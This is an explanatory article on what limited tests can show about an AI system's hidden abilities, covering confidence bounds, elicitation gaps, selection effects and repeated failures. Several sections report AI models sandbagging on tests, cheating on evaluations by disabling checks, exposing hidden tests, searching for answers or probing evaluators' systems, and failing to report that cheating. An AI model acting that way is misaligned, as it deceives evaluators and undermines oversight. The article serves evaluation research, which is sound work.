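# Inferring an AI system's hidden abilities from limited tests: what probing can and cannot establish

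## What is being inferred when a system is probed for hidden abilities?

Capability evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers give the system tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or simulated computer networks to break into. Their scores inform decisions about whether the company releases the system and with what safeguards. Each test only samples what the system can do, because testers make a limited number of attempts, word their instructions in one or a few ways, and limit the time or text allowed for each attempt. A hidden ability is one that the system has but that no test has yet brought out.

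Statisticians have long worked with incomplete samples. Medical researchers estimate survival times from studies that end while some patients are still alive, and Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method in 1958. Ecologists estimate how many species live in a forest from a survey that has missed some of them. The theory of missing data deals with answers that were never received, including cases where they differ from the answers that were. AI researchers met the problem in practice. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on testing for dangerous abilities, warned that models sometimes have capabilities unknown to the research community. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) put the point in its usual form in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, writing that tests can set lower bounds on what a system can do, but not upper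 bounds. By October 2026, Mahran (2026) could call this "a commonplace of AI evaluation" in *What Lies Beyond Perception*.

### Capability as a maximum

A single task, x, might be to find the flaw in a certain program and write code that exploits it. Elicitation, e, is everything the testers do to bring out performance. It includes the prompt's wording, connected tools, repeated attempts, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and the scaffold, which is software that feeds a model's output back to it so it can work in steps. Testers at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also had several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. The budget, b, is the cap on steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes).

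A probe is one attempt at one task under one choice of e and b. Chance plays a part in the outcome, because language models usually pick their words by a weighted random draw and may answer the same prompt differently the next time. So define

p(x, e, b) = the chance that the system succeeds at task x under elicitation e with budget b.

The system's capability at x is the highest value that p reaches under any permitted elicitation and within a stated budget:

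C(x) = the maximum of p(x, e, b) over every e in the permitted set E and every b up to the limit B.

Now suppose that testers have tried one permitted setting, e₀ with b₀. Two lines show what they have learned about C(x):

The pair (e₀, b₀) is one of the settings over which the maximum runs.
Therefore p(x, e₀, b₀) ≤ C(x).

The capability is the maximum success rate across settings, so the success rate in any tested setting is a lower bound on it. This follows from the definition of a maximum, without any facts about AI, and therefore doesn't show how far above the bound the capability lies.

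The difference between the performance a tester obtained and the best that anyone could have obtained is called the elicitation gap, and it can be large. Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, cite results from a test called CyberSecEval 2. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The elicitation gap in the original result was therefore at least 66 percentage points.

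The example also shows that interpreting a single score involves two steps. Testers first use a handful of successes and failures to estimate p in the setting they used. From that estimate, they then infer the maximum over all the settings they did not use. More attempts help only with the first step. A thousand further runs under the original CyberSecEval set-up would have measured the 5% more precisely but would not have revealed the 71%.

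Much depends on what counts as permitted. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a user who instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly without doing the addition. If E contained such prompts, every system that can copy text would have a capability of nearly 1 at every task with a known answer, so E has to exclude help that does the task for the system. Fine-tuning is a harder case because Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters, the numbers set during training, and by that convention a fine-tuned model is a different model. Testers concerned about misuse usually include fine-tuning in E anyway, because an attacker who has the parameters can also fine-tune the model.

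The abilities testers need to consider depend on the purpose of the test. Barnett and Thiergart argue that when the concern is misuse by people, testers need only consider abilities that people could draw out of the system. They see no such limit when the concern is a system that might act on its own against its developers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester has found a way to bring out.

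Most published benchmark scores rest on a different idea of capability, that it is an average. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that a score is evidence of capability only given some theory of what capability is, and that nearly all evaluations adopt this one without saying so. Suppose a system solves a task 20% of the time under one wording, 40% under a second and 90% under a third, and that users choose the three equally often. Its average is 50% and its maximum is 90%. If capability is the average, the asymmetry between lower and upper bounds disappears, because a random sample of wordings can overstate the average as easily as understate it, and a large enough sample bounds it closely from above and below. Jo and Wilson hold that no theory of capability is strictly better than the others. An average suits a company that wants to know how well a product will serve its ordinary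 customers. For hidden abilities the maximum is the better choice, because one person who finds the third wording can share it with everyone else.

### Why "it can" and "it cannot" need different evidence

A person with a ring of two hundred keys wants to know whether any of them opens a locked door. Finding one that turns is enough to show that one does, but to show that none does, the person has to try every key properly, since a stiff lock may open only after some jiggling. After fifty keys have failed, the person still doesn't know whether any key opens the door.

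The keys correspond to ways of asking, and the jiggling to the budget. "C(x) is at least one half" means that the system succeeds at least half the time in some permitted setting, so a single setting can prove it. "C(x) is below one half" means that the system succeeds less than half the time in every permitted setting. The number of possible prompts, tools and scaffolds for an AI system is practically endless, so unlike the keys on a ring, they can't all be tried.

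Barnett and Thiergart's "cannot" is a little stronger than this logic supports. Failures can set an upper bound, but only when combined with an assumption about the untried settings. If testers had good grounds to believe that no scaffold could add more than ten points to GPT-4 Turbo's 5%, they could have put its ceiling at 15%. That assumption would have been badly wrong. So a dispute over whether a system lacks an ability is largely about such assumptions, and the test results alone do not settle it.

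### Rare and reliable success

A single success proves only that p is above zero, and p may still be very small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. Kenny denies that the player has the ability to hit it. Others distinguish two senses of "able". A person who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in the thin sense that it happened, but not in the sense of having control over it.

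Harding and Sharadin imagine an extreme case, a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could, by luck, give any answer that a language model could give. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the correct answer is ten tokens long, its chance of giving that answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. The claim that a system "can succeed", with no success rate stated, is therefore true of UNIFORM for every task that has a written answer.

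Repetition matters a good deal for systems that fall between UNIFORM and a dependable system. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, from capability, which is whether the model can reach a correct answer at all. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.01, this gives 1% with one attempt, 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The 63% is useful only if somebody can tell the correct attempt from the rest. An intruder knows at once which attack opened the machine, but a patient given a hundred different answers to a medical question is no better off than before, because the patient can't tell which one is right.

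Researchers use different cutoffs for the success rate at which a system counts as able to do a task. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* counts a question as within reach if the success rate p exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a success rate below about 0.023 as effectively zero. A system that succeeds once in two hundred attempts, a rate of 0.005, would count as capable under the lowest of these thresholds and incapable under the highest.

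An overall pass rate can hide the same difference. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. At first it solves nine tasks every time and the tenth never, a pass rate of 90%. Its pass rate could then fall to 60% in two ways. It could solve six tasks every time and the other four never, or it could still solve nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, succeeding on 24 of the 40 attempts overall. In the second case, the model has become less reliable but can still do every task it could do before.

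For others to be able to check a capability claim, it must therefore specify the task, the success rate, the budget and the help permitted. "The system can hack" specifies none of these. A checkable version would be "With a code interpreter and no other help, and at most ten million tokens per attempt, the system exploits this flaw in at least half of its attempts." Published work often omits such details. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited research papers that evaluate language models. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before they answer, they found that only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on. They also estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. They regard a capability claim that omits how the capability was elicited as only a claim about one testing configuration.

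### Five ways an ability stays unseen

An ability may be present and leave no trace in the results for any of five reasons:

- Too few attempts. A system that succeeds 1% of the time will fail ten times out of ten in about nine tests out of ten, since 0.99¹⁰ is roughly 0.90.
- Too little room to finish. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from 2026, describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Extra attempts are no cure if every one of them ends too early. While scores still rise with the budget, AISI treats the last score as a lower bound.
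- The wrong way of asking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to a child who fails a psychological test because she does not understand how the question is worded. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort scored 62.7% with software that let it carry forward only its own notes. With software that also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next it scored 98.6%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The better run cost a third less, so a shortage of money does not explain the lower score.
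- Tests that are too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A perfect score leaves no failed task to mark where the ability ends.
- Concealment. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the developer built it in or the system chose it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, worked with eleven models trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. By altering the models' internal activity they recovered between 94% and 101% of the difference between the sandbagged score and the honest one. Their models had a known ability to recover; Mahran proves that no test of behaviour alone can expose a system that imitates a weaker one exactly.

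Except when the test is too easy, a hidden ability shows up as a failed attempt, which is also what a system without the ability produces. Testers have to change the conditions to tell the causes apart. AISI, for instance, runs models at several token budgets to distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

### Censored runs and truncated data

Programmers and statisticians use the word "truncated" differently, which causes trouble when AI testers borrow from statistics. Programmers say a model's output was truncated when it ran into the token limit. Statisticians would call that run censored, because it was recorded but is incomplete. They use "truncated" for data that are missing cases that never entered the record, so nobody knows how many there were. Insurance has examples of both. When a loss exceeds the policy's limit, the insurer records it at the limit and knows that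 the true figure is higher, which is censoring. Losses too small to be worth a claim never reach the insurer, which is truncation.

Suppose testers start 200 runs, each capped at two million tokens, and 90 succeed, 90 fail outright and 20 hit the cap. If the log marks those 20 as unfinished at two million tokens, they are censored. An analyst knows that they had not succeeded by that point, and statistical methods exist for using such partial information. If somebody deletes the 20 runs as technical faults and publishes the other 180, the data are truncated. The success rate rises from 45% (90 of 200) to 50% (90 of 180), and a reader of the published table cannot tell that runs are missing.

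## What does an observed success establish?

If a system succeeds in three attempts out of ten, its pass rate is 30%, but ten attempts are few and the system may have been lucky. Testers who want a floor under the true success rate p need to allow for that luck. The standard calculation is the exact binomial bound, which the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. Suppose that k of n attempts succeeded. The 95% lower bound is the rate p_L at which a result that good or better would have a chance of exactly 5%:

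P(k or more successes in n attempts, if the true rate is p_L) = 0.05.

For one success in ten attempts, we find the lower bound p_L by setting the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, equal to 0.05. This gives p_L = 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5%. For three successes in ten, we need a computer to solve the equation, and p_L is 8.7%. If the true success rate were below 8.7%, three or more successes in ten attempts would occur less than 5% of the time.

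| Successes | Attempts | Pass rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 30 | 100 | 30% | 22% |

A tester who always follows this rule will set the floor too high in at most one case out of twenty. The success rate in a tested setting can't exceed the capability, so the same floor applies to the capability.

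The rule assumes that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance, that every attempt had the same chance of success, and that no attempt influenced another. The last assumption fails if an agent can read files from its earlier attempts. If each of the n attempts is at a different task, the bound applies to the average success rate over tasks of that kind, provided the n tasks are a fair sample of them.

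### Choosing the best of many

Testers usually try more than one prompt. Suppose they write 50 prompts, each with a true success rate of 10%, and run each one 20 times. The probability that a given prompt scores at least 25% (five or more successes) is 0.043, but the probability that at least one of the 50 does is 1 − 0.957⁵⁰, or about 0.89. On average, the best prompt scores 27%, nearly three times its true rate.

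The lower bound can also be too high. Five successes in 20 give a lower bound of 10.4%, which is above the true rate of 10%. The bound exceeds the true rate 4.3% of the time for a prompt chosen in advance, which is within the 5% the method allows, but 89% of the time for the best of 50 prompts.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size, which, leaving aside errors common to all candidates, is

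overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidate prompts' measured scores, and h² is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences between the prompts. The factor κ grows with the number of prompts and is about 2.2 for 50 of them. The winner's lead is entirely luck if all the prompts are equally good, since h² is then zero, and half luck if h² is 0.5.

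Picking the top model on a public leaderboard inflates its score in the same way as picking the best prompt. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the inflation by drawing smaller random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again on each. They measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on the full set, then scaled that gap to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks with 173 models on its leaderboard, the correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

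Xu and colleagues also checked the method by using half of the tasks to pick the winner and the other half to re-score it. The average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. Because the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, halving it takes four times as many tasks. The winning score in a test with 20 runs per prompt is therefore inflated much more than the top score on a leaderboard with 500 tasks.

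### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to run the chosen prompt again and count only the new runs. The ordinary bound is then valid, because the tester picked the prompt before seeing the new results. In the example, a hundred new runs would produce about ten successes, giving a lower bound of 5.5%.

If a prompt works only on certain tasks, rerunning those tasks can't show that it fails on others. For example, a prompt that contains a hint about one program's flaw will keep scoring well on that program. Testers therefore develop the prompt and scaffold on one set of tasks and run the final test on another.

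METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses separate sets of tasks to tune its setup and test models. Its staff first use a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. They then launch six independent runs of each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Six runs give little information about any one task, since even six successes support a floor of only 61% on the model's chance of success, and one success in six supports a floor of 0.9%. METR combines the results from over a hundred tasks to estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

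When no further runs are possible, the tester can correct for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the 50 prompts, giving each a 99.9% bound. All 50 bounds, including the winner's, then hold together with 95% confidence. The winner's five successes in 20 now support a floor of 4.0%. Pooling gives a higher floor in this example because the 1,000 runs together yield around 100 successes. These support a floor of about 8.5% for the average success rate across prompts, and the best prompt's rate is at least as high as that average.

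Automated tuning, in which a program may write, score and rewrite prompts many times, makes a success harder to interpret. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that a single score can then be read as answering two different questions: which candidate scored best on the tasks used in the search, and how well, on average, the product of such a search would do on new tasks.

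Zhang and colleagues' method freezes the shortlist when the search ends, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks. One part of each split sets each candidate's weight, and the other part supplies the scores. The result estimates a weighted average over the shortlist. The best candidate must do at least as well as any such average, so a lower bound on the average is also a lower bound on the capability. In tests with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, an exam-question benchmark, they found that reporting results this way could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default one.

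A tester can also search over time by watching the results come in and stopping when they look good. If the tester recalculates the ordinary bound after every run and keeps going long enough, the bound will eventually rise above the true rate. Confidence sequences, which Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967, are bounds that hold simultaneously after every run, so the tester can stop at any time.

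One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the success rate is p, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by twenty, so the tester can rule out every p against which the gambler has done so. If the gambler spreads the stake evenly over all possible rates, three successes in ten attempts support a floor of 3.7% instead of 8.7%, and 30 in 100 support 17% instead of 22%. These floors are lower because they must hold no matter when the tester stops.

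### What a single verified success proves

Searching across many prompts does not weaken the claim that the success rate is above zero. If 1,000 runs across 50 prompts produce one genuine success, the prompt that produced it has a success rate above zero, no matter why the tester tried it or how many other prompts failed. This claim is modest, because the lower bound for one success in 1,000 is about 0.005%.

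A single success can still be useful. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for giving agents a few long, messy, real-world jobs and reading the records closely. They accept that one success is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go, but they value it as an early warning, because what an agent does once under favourable conditions may soon become common.

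However, a longer search makes a false success more likely when the check on successes is imperfect. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly passes one in 1,000 failed attempts. A system with no ability then has a 63% chance of at least one false success in 1,000 attempts. A lone success at the end of a long search therefore needs closer inspection than a success on the first try.

### How a success can be false

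Guessing is the easiest cause to allow for, because its success rate is often known. On a test of 20 questions with four options each, a system that guesses at random gets eight or more right about one time in ten. A score of eight, or 40%, has a lower bound of 22%, which is below the 25% that a guesser averages, so it does not show that the system knows anything. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common hacking test, the system has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers, which a blind guess has almost no chance of matching.

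Leaked answers are harder to exclude. A benchmark's questions and answers may be in the model's training data, or the model may find them during the test. Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call this solution contamination. In CAISI's own records, they found that some models had searched the internet for walkthroughs of hacking exercises, and others had installed a newer version of the program they were supposed to repair. CAISI also cites a finding by the company Scale AI that models' performance fell by about 15% once testers blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks. A leaked answer has the same effect as a prompt that contains the answer, and the permitted set E has to exclude such prompts.

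Hamin and Edelman's other category is grader gaming, in which a model satisfies the scoring software without doing the task. On one cybersecurity benchmark, models crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On a programming benchmark, they disabled the checks that their code was meant to pass. CAISI holds that the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement, even if the model broke no stated rule and could not have known better. By that standard, a run can be worthless as evidence about the intended task and still be good evidence of another ability, such as breaking into the scoring software to extract the answer.

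AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that was impossible to solve because staff had misconfigured it. The model tried to reach AISI's own test systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic have deliberately built impossible tasks, because no model can legitimately pass one. According to CAISI, some leading models cheated on most of these researchers' tasks.

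If a person helps an AI system during a test, its success doesn't establish that it can do the task alone. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but a person had to step in once when it could no longer find some credentials. This result supports the claim that the agent can publish an app with one intervention. To claim that it can do so alone, a tester would need another run in which it succeeds without help. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want testers to document every intervention.

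Finally, the grader may be wrong. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in 2026 after an audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. Flawed tests can credit a model with an ability it lacks, but they can also reject correct work and so hide an ability it has. Graders that are language models can also be fooled. Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that a "null model", which gives the same reply to every question, could score 86.5% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with a reply designed to mislead the judge.

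### How often evaluators find cheating

Published rates of cheating differ more than a hundredfold, partly because researchers count different things. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, Hamin and Edelman found that at least 0.3% of all runs succeeded through cheating. On CAISI's internal version of another benchmark, CVE-Bench, the figure was 4.8%. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks, with web search available and no instruction against cheating. They found signs of cheating in 78 of 210 passes, or 37.1%. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed with no signs of cheating.

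They report a share of passes, while CAISI reports a share of all runs. They also flagged any search that named the competition, even if it found nothing useful, so some flagged passes may have been honest work. Whether flagged passes count matters a great deal for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which passed ten tasks, two of them cleanly. If the 23 tasks are treated as a random sample, ten passes support a lower bound of 26% on its average success rate, and two passes support a lower bound of 1.6%.

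Neither figure is a good estimate of what GPT-5.4 could do. When Kouremetis and colleagues added an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, the same model passed eleven tasks, nine of them cleanly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean passes to twenty. The researchers ran each combination only once and warn that differences of up to four tasks may be chance, but these are larger. A cheated pass leaves open whether the model could have done the task honestly, because the shortcut took the place of the honest attempt.

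AISI counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss cases.

Cheating rates vary much more among newer models. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, put the share of runs with cheating at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These differences show that a correction measured on one model can't be carried over to another. The rates themselves can't be used to correct a model's score on a hacking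 test, because Gray Swan's 25 scenarios are ordinary jobs designed to reveal cheating.

### Checking the records

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check. AISI found that models did not reliably report their cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted it too. Evaluators therefore review transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did.

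CAISI has several models review each transcript alongside the original score and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that cheating took place from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a detection if the average is at least 5. Kouremetis and colleagues used one reviewing model and found that it overlooked evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a search for telltale commands and phrases, had the model reconsider cases where it and the search disagreed, and left unresolved cases to a person. A person may never see evidence that both the model and the search miss. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results.

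METR's staff look for suspicious runs by hand, with language models and with keyword searches. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. They also check whether the model had enough tokens. About 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but with restarts, repairs and review the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Even after a careful review, evaluators must decide how to score the runs they reject. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In some runs, the model put code in its trial submissions that exposed the task's hidden tests. METR usually measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The result was 11.3 hours with the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded,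 and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes.

METR's standard practice is to count them as failures, which suits a lower bound because it gives the model no credit for work it may not have done. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the confidence interval then ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

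## What do repeated failures establish?

Counting doubtful runs as failures is a cautious way to set a lower bound on a system's ability, but setting an upper bound requires genuine failures, usually a great many of them.

Suppose a system succeeds with chance p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate p_U at which that chance is exactly 5%:

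(1 − p_U)^n = 0.05, which gives p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure, but only for samples of more than 30, because 3/n is too high for smaller ones.

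| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

METR usually runs a task six times. If all six runs fail, the system could still succeed more than a third of the time. Showing that a success rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs with no successes.

### Small rates and cheap attempts

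A ceiling of 1% is less reassuring when attempts are cheap, because repetition makes even a rare success likely. Putting the upper bound p_U into the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives the highest chance of success in k further attempts that n failures leave open:

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

After 300 failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on an attacker's chance of at least one success is 26% for another 30 attempts, 63% for another 100 and 95% for another 300. To keep that bound below 5%, testers need about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker will make, or about 5,800 for an attacker with 100 attempts.

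Very small rates matter in widely used systems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a response that occurs once in a million messages would appear about 2,500 times a day, and testers would need three million failures to show that its rate was lower than one in a million.

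### What the ceiling covers

Repeated failures set an upper bound only on how well the system performs with the testers' way of asking and their budget. They don't set an upper bound on what the system can do, although a success does set a lower bound.

In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models on 1,000 problems from each of three benchmarks, sampling six answers per problem. Depending on the model and benchmark, 5% to 44% of the problems received no correct answer. The researchers then ran each model six more times without random sampling, taking the most probable token at each step. In five of these runs, they first overwrote one of the model's internal states, for example with zeros or random numbers. The six runs solved 10% to 29% of the problems that had received no correct answer from sampling.

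Six more ordinary samples would probably have solved some of these problems too, since six failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 39%. Zhou and colleagues also caution that their results do not show what an unmodified model can do in ordinary use. But if the permitted set E includes such modifications, the model's capability may exceed the limit inferred from the first six failures.

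The bound also depends on how the attempts are spread over tasks. If a system fails all 600 attempts at one task, the upper bound on its success rate at that task is 0.5%. If it fails six attempts at each of 100 tasks, the 0.5% bound applies only to its average success rate over those tasks, and the bound for any one of them is 39%. If it fails a single attempt at each of 600 tasks, the bound for any one task is 95%.

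For example, a system might succeed 30% of the time on one of the 100 tasks and never on the others. With six attempts per task, it would still fail all 600 attempts about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). If it made all 600 attempts at the task it can sometimes do, its chance of failing every time would be about 1 in 10⁹³.

Repeated failures are weaker evidence of inability when the failed tasks are picked out from a mixed set of results. If a system has a 30% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and tries each one six times, it will fail every attempt on about 12 of them by chance. A list of "unsolved" tasks drawn up afterwards would contain only tasks that the system can sometimes do.

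Some failures result from flaws in the test. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audited 125 tasks that no AI agent had legitimately passed during the development of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of computer tasks. In 14 of them, the task author's reference solution failed. Technical faults caused at least half of the failures in another eight, and four more could be passed only by tricking the grader. For another 21, the records did not establish that a working solution existed. The remaining 78 tasks were credible evidence of something the agents could not do, but the records showed more than one run of the reference solution for only 25 of them.

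On one of the faulty tasks, all 18 attempts broke down before the agent had done any substantial work, so they put no upper limit on its success rate at the task. Eighteen genuine, independent failures would have put that limit at 15%.

### Tasks labelled unsolvable

Researchers often conclude that a task is beyond a system after only a few failures. *AOI* (2026), which describes agents that diagnose faults in cloud services, reports 29 tasks that failed in all five runs and calls them "hard capability boundaries". But a task that fails five times in five runs could still have a success rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

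*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) interprets similar results more cautiously. A small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks on all eight attempts. In eight further runs of each task, modified versions of the agent solved seven of the 83. This does not prove that the modifications helped, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes the same point about problems used in training. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight straight attempts, but is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256.

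In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that some mathematics problems are "unlearnable" because a model occasionally solves them but barely improves with training. To study how reliable this label is, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 1,023 problems in five separate runs, with eight attempts at a problem each time it came up.

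The published procedure for finding unlearnable problems selects those with a success rate of at most 10%, then excludes any for which the model never earned a reward in training. This excluded 218 problems. When Chakma and colleagues later gave the model 128 attempts at each problem, it solved 116 of those 218, more than half, at least once. The model changed during training, so the earlier failures may not all have been bad luck.

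They also examined how consistently the same problems get the "at most 10%" label when only the sampled answers change. With eight attempts, a problem gets this label only if all eight fail, because one success is already 12.5%. They measured agreement between two tests as the number of problems labelled hard in both, divided by the number labelled hard in at least one.

| Attempts per problem | Predicted agreement | Measured agreement |
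|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | – |
| 16 | 0.73 | – |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 | – |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | – |

The predictions are based on an estimate of how success rates vary across the problems. The researchers fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the results. The last two rows go beyond their data, and the researchers advise against relying on those rows without further measurement. Another model or set of problems would give different figures, because agreement depends on how many problems have success rates close to 10%.

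The results also depend on how testers combine attempts. When Chakma and colleagues judged all 128 attempts together, agreement was 0.88. When they split the same number into four blocks of 32 and kept only problems labelled hard in every block, it fell to 0.79. Two ways of combining labels from the five training runs produced lists of 74 and 228 problems. The evidence still supported slow learning, as the "unlearnable" problems did improve, but at about a third of the rate of those classed as learnable.

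Much longer runs of failures can also mislead. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained further. The original model failed all 128 attempts at each of 20 image descriptions that the further-trained version could handle. Given 1,024 attempts, it produced a correct image for half of the descriptions. We would expect this pattern if successes were rare. At a success rate of 0.5%, 128 attempts all fail about half the time, while 1,024 attempts produce at least one success 99% of the time.

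### How far a clean result should change a belief

The probability that a system is dangerous depends partly on the evidence available before the test, so an upper bound on its success rate isn't enough to determine that probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting beliefs can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has occurred. After 300 failures, someone who began by treating all success rates as equally likely should expect a rate of 0.33%. Someone who began with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, should expect about half that.

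*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a result should shift a belief, however strongly it was held beforehand. In red teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. A result is clean if every attempt fails.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. In one, the model has an elevated harm rate, p_u. In the other it has an acceptable rate, p_s, which in the main examples is half of p_u. After n clean, independent trials, the odds that the rate is elevated should be multiplied by the likelihood ratio

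Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

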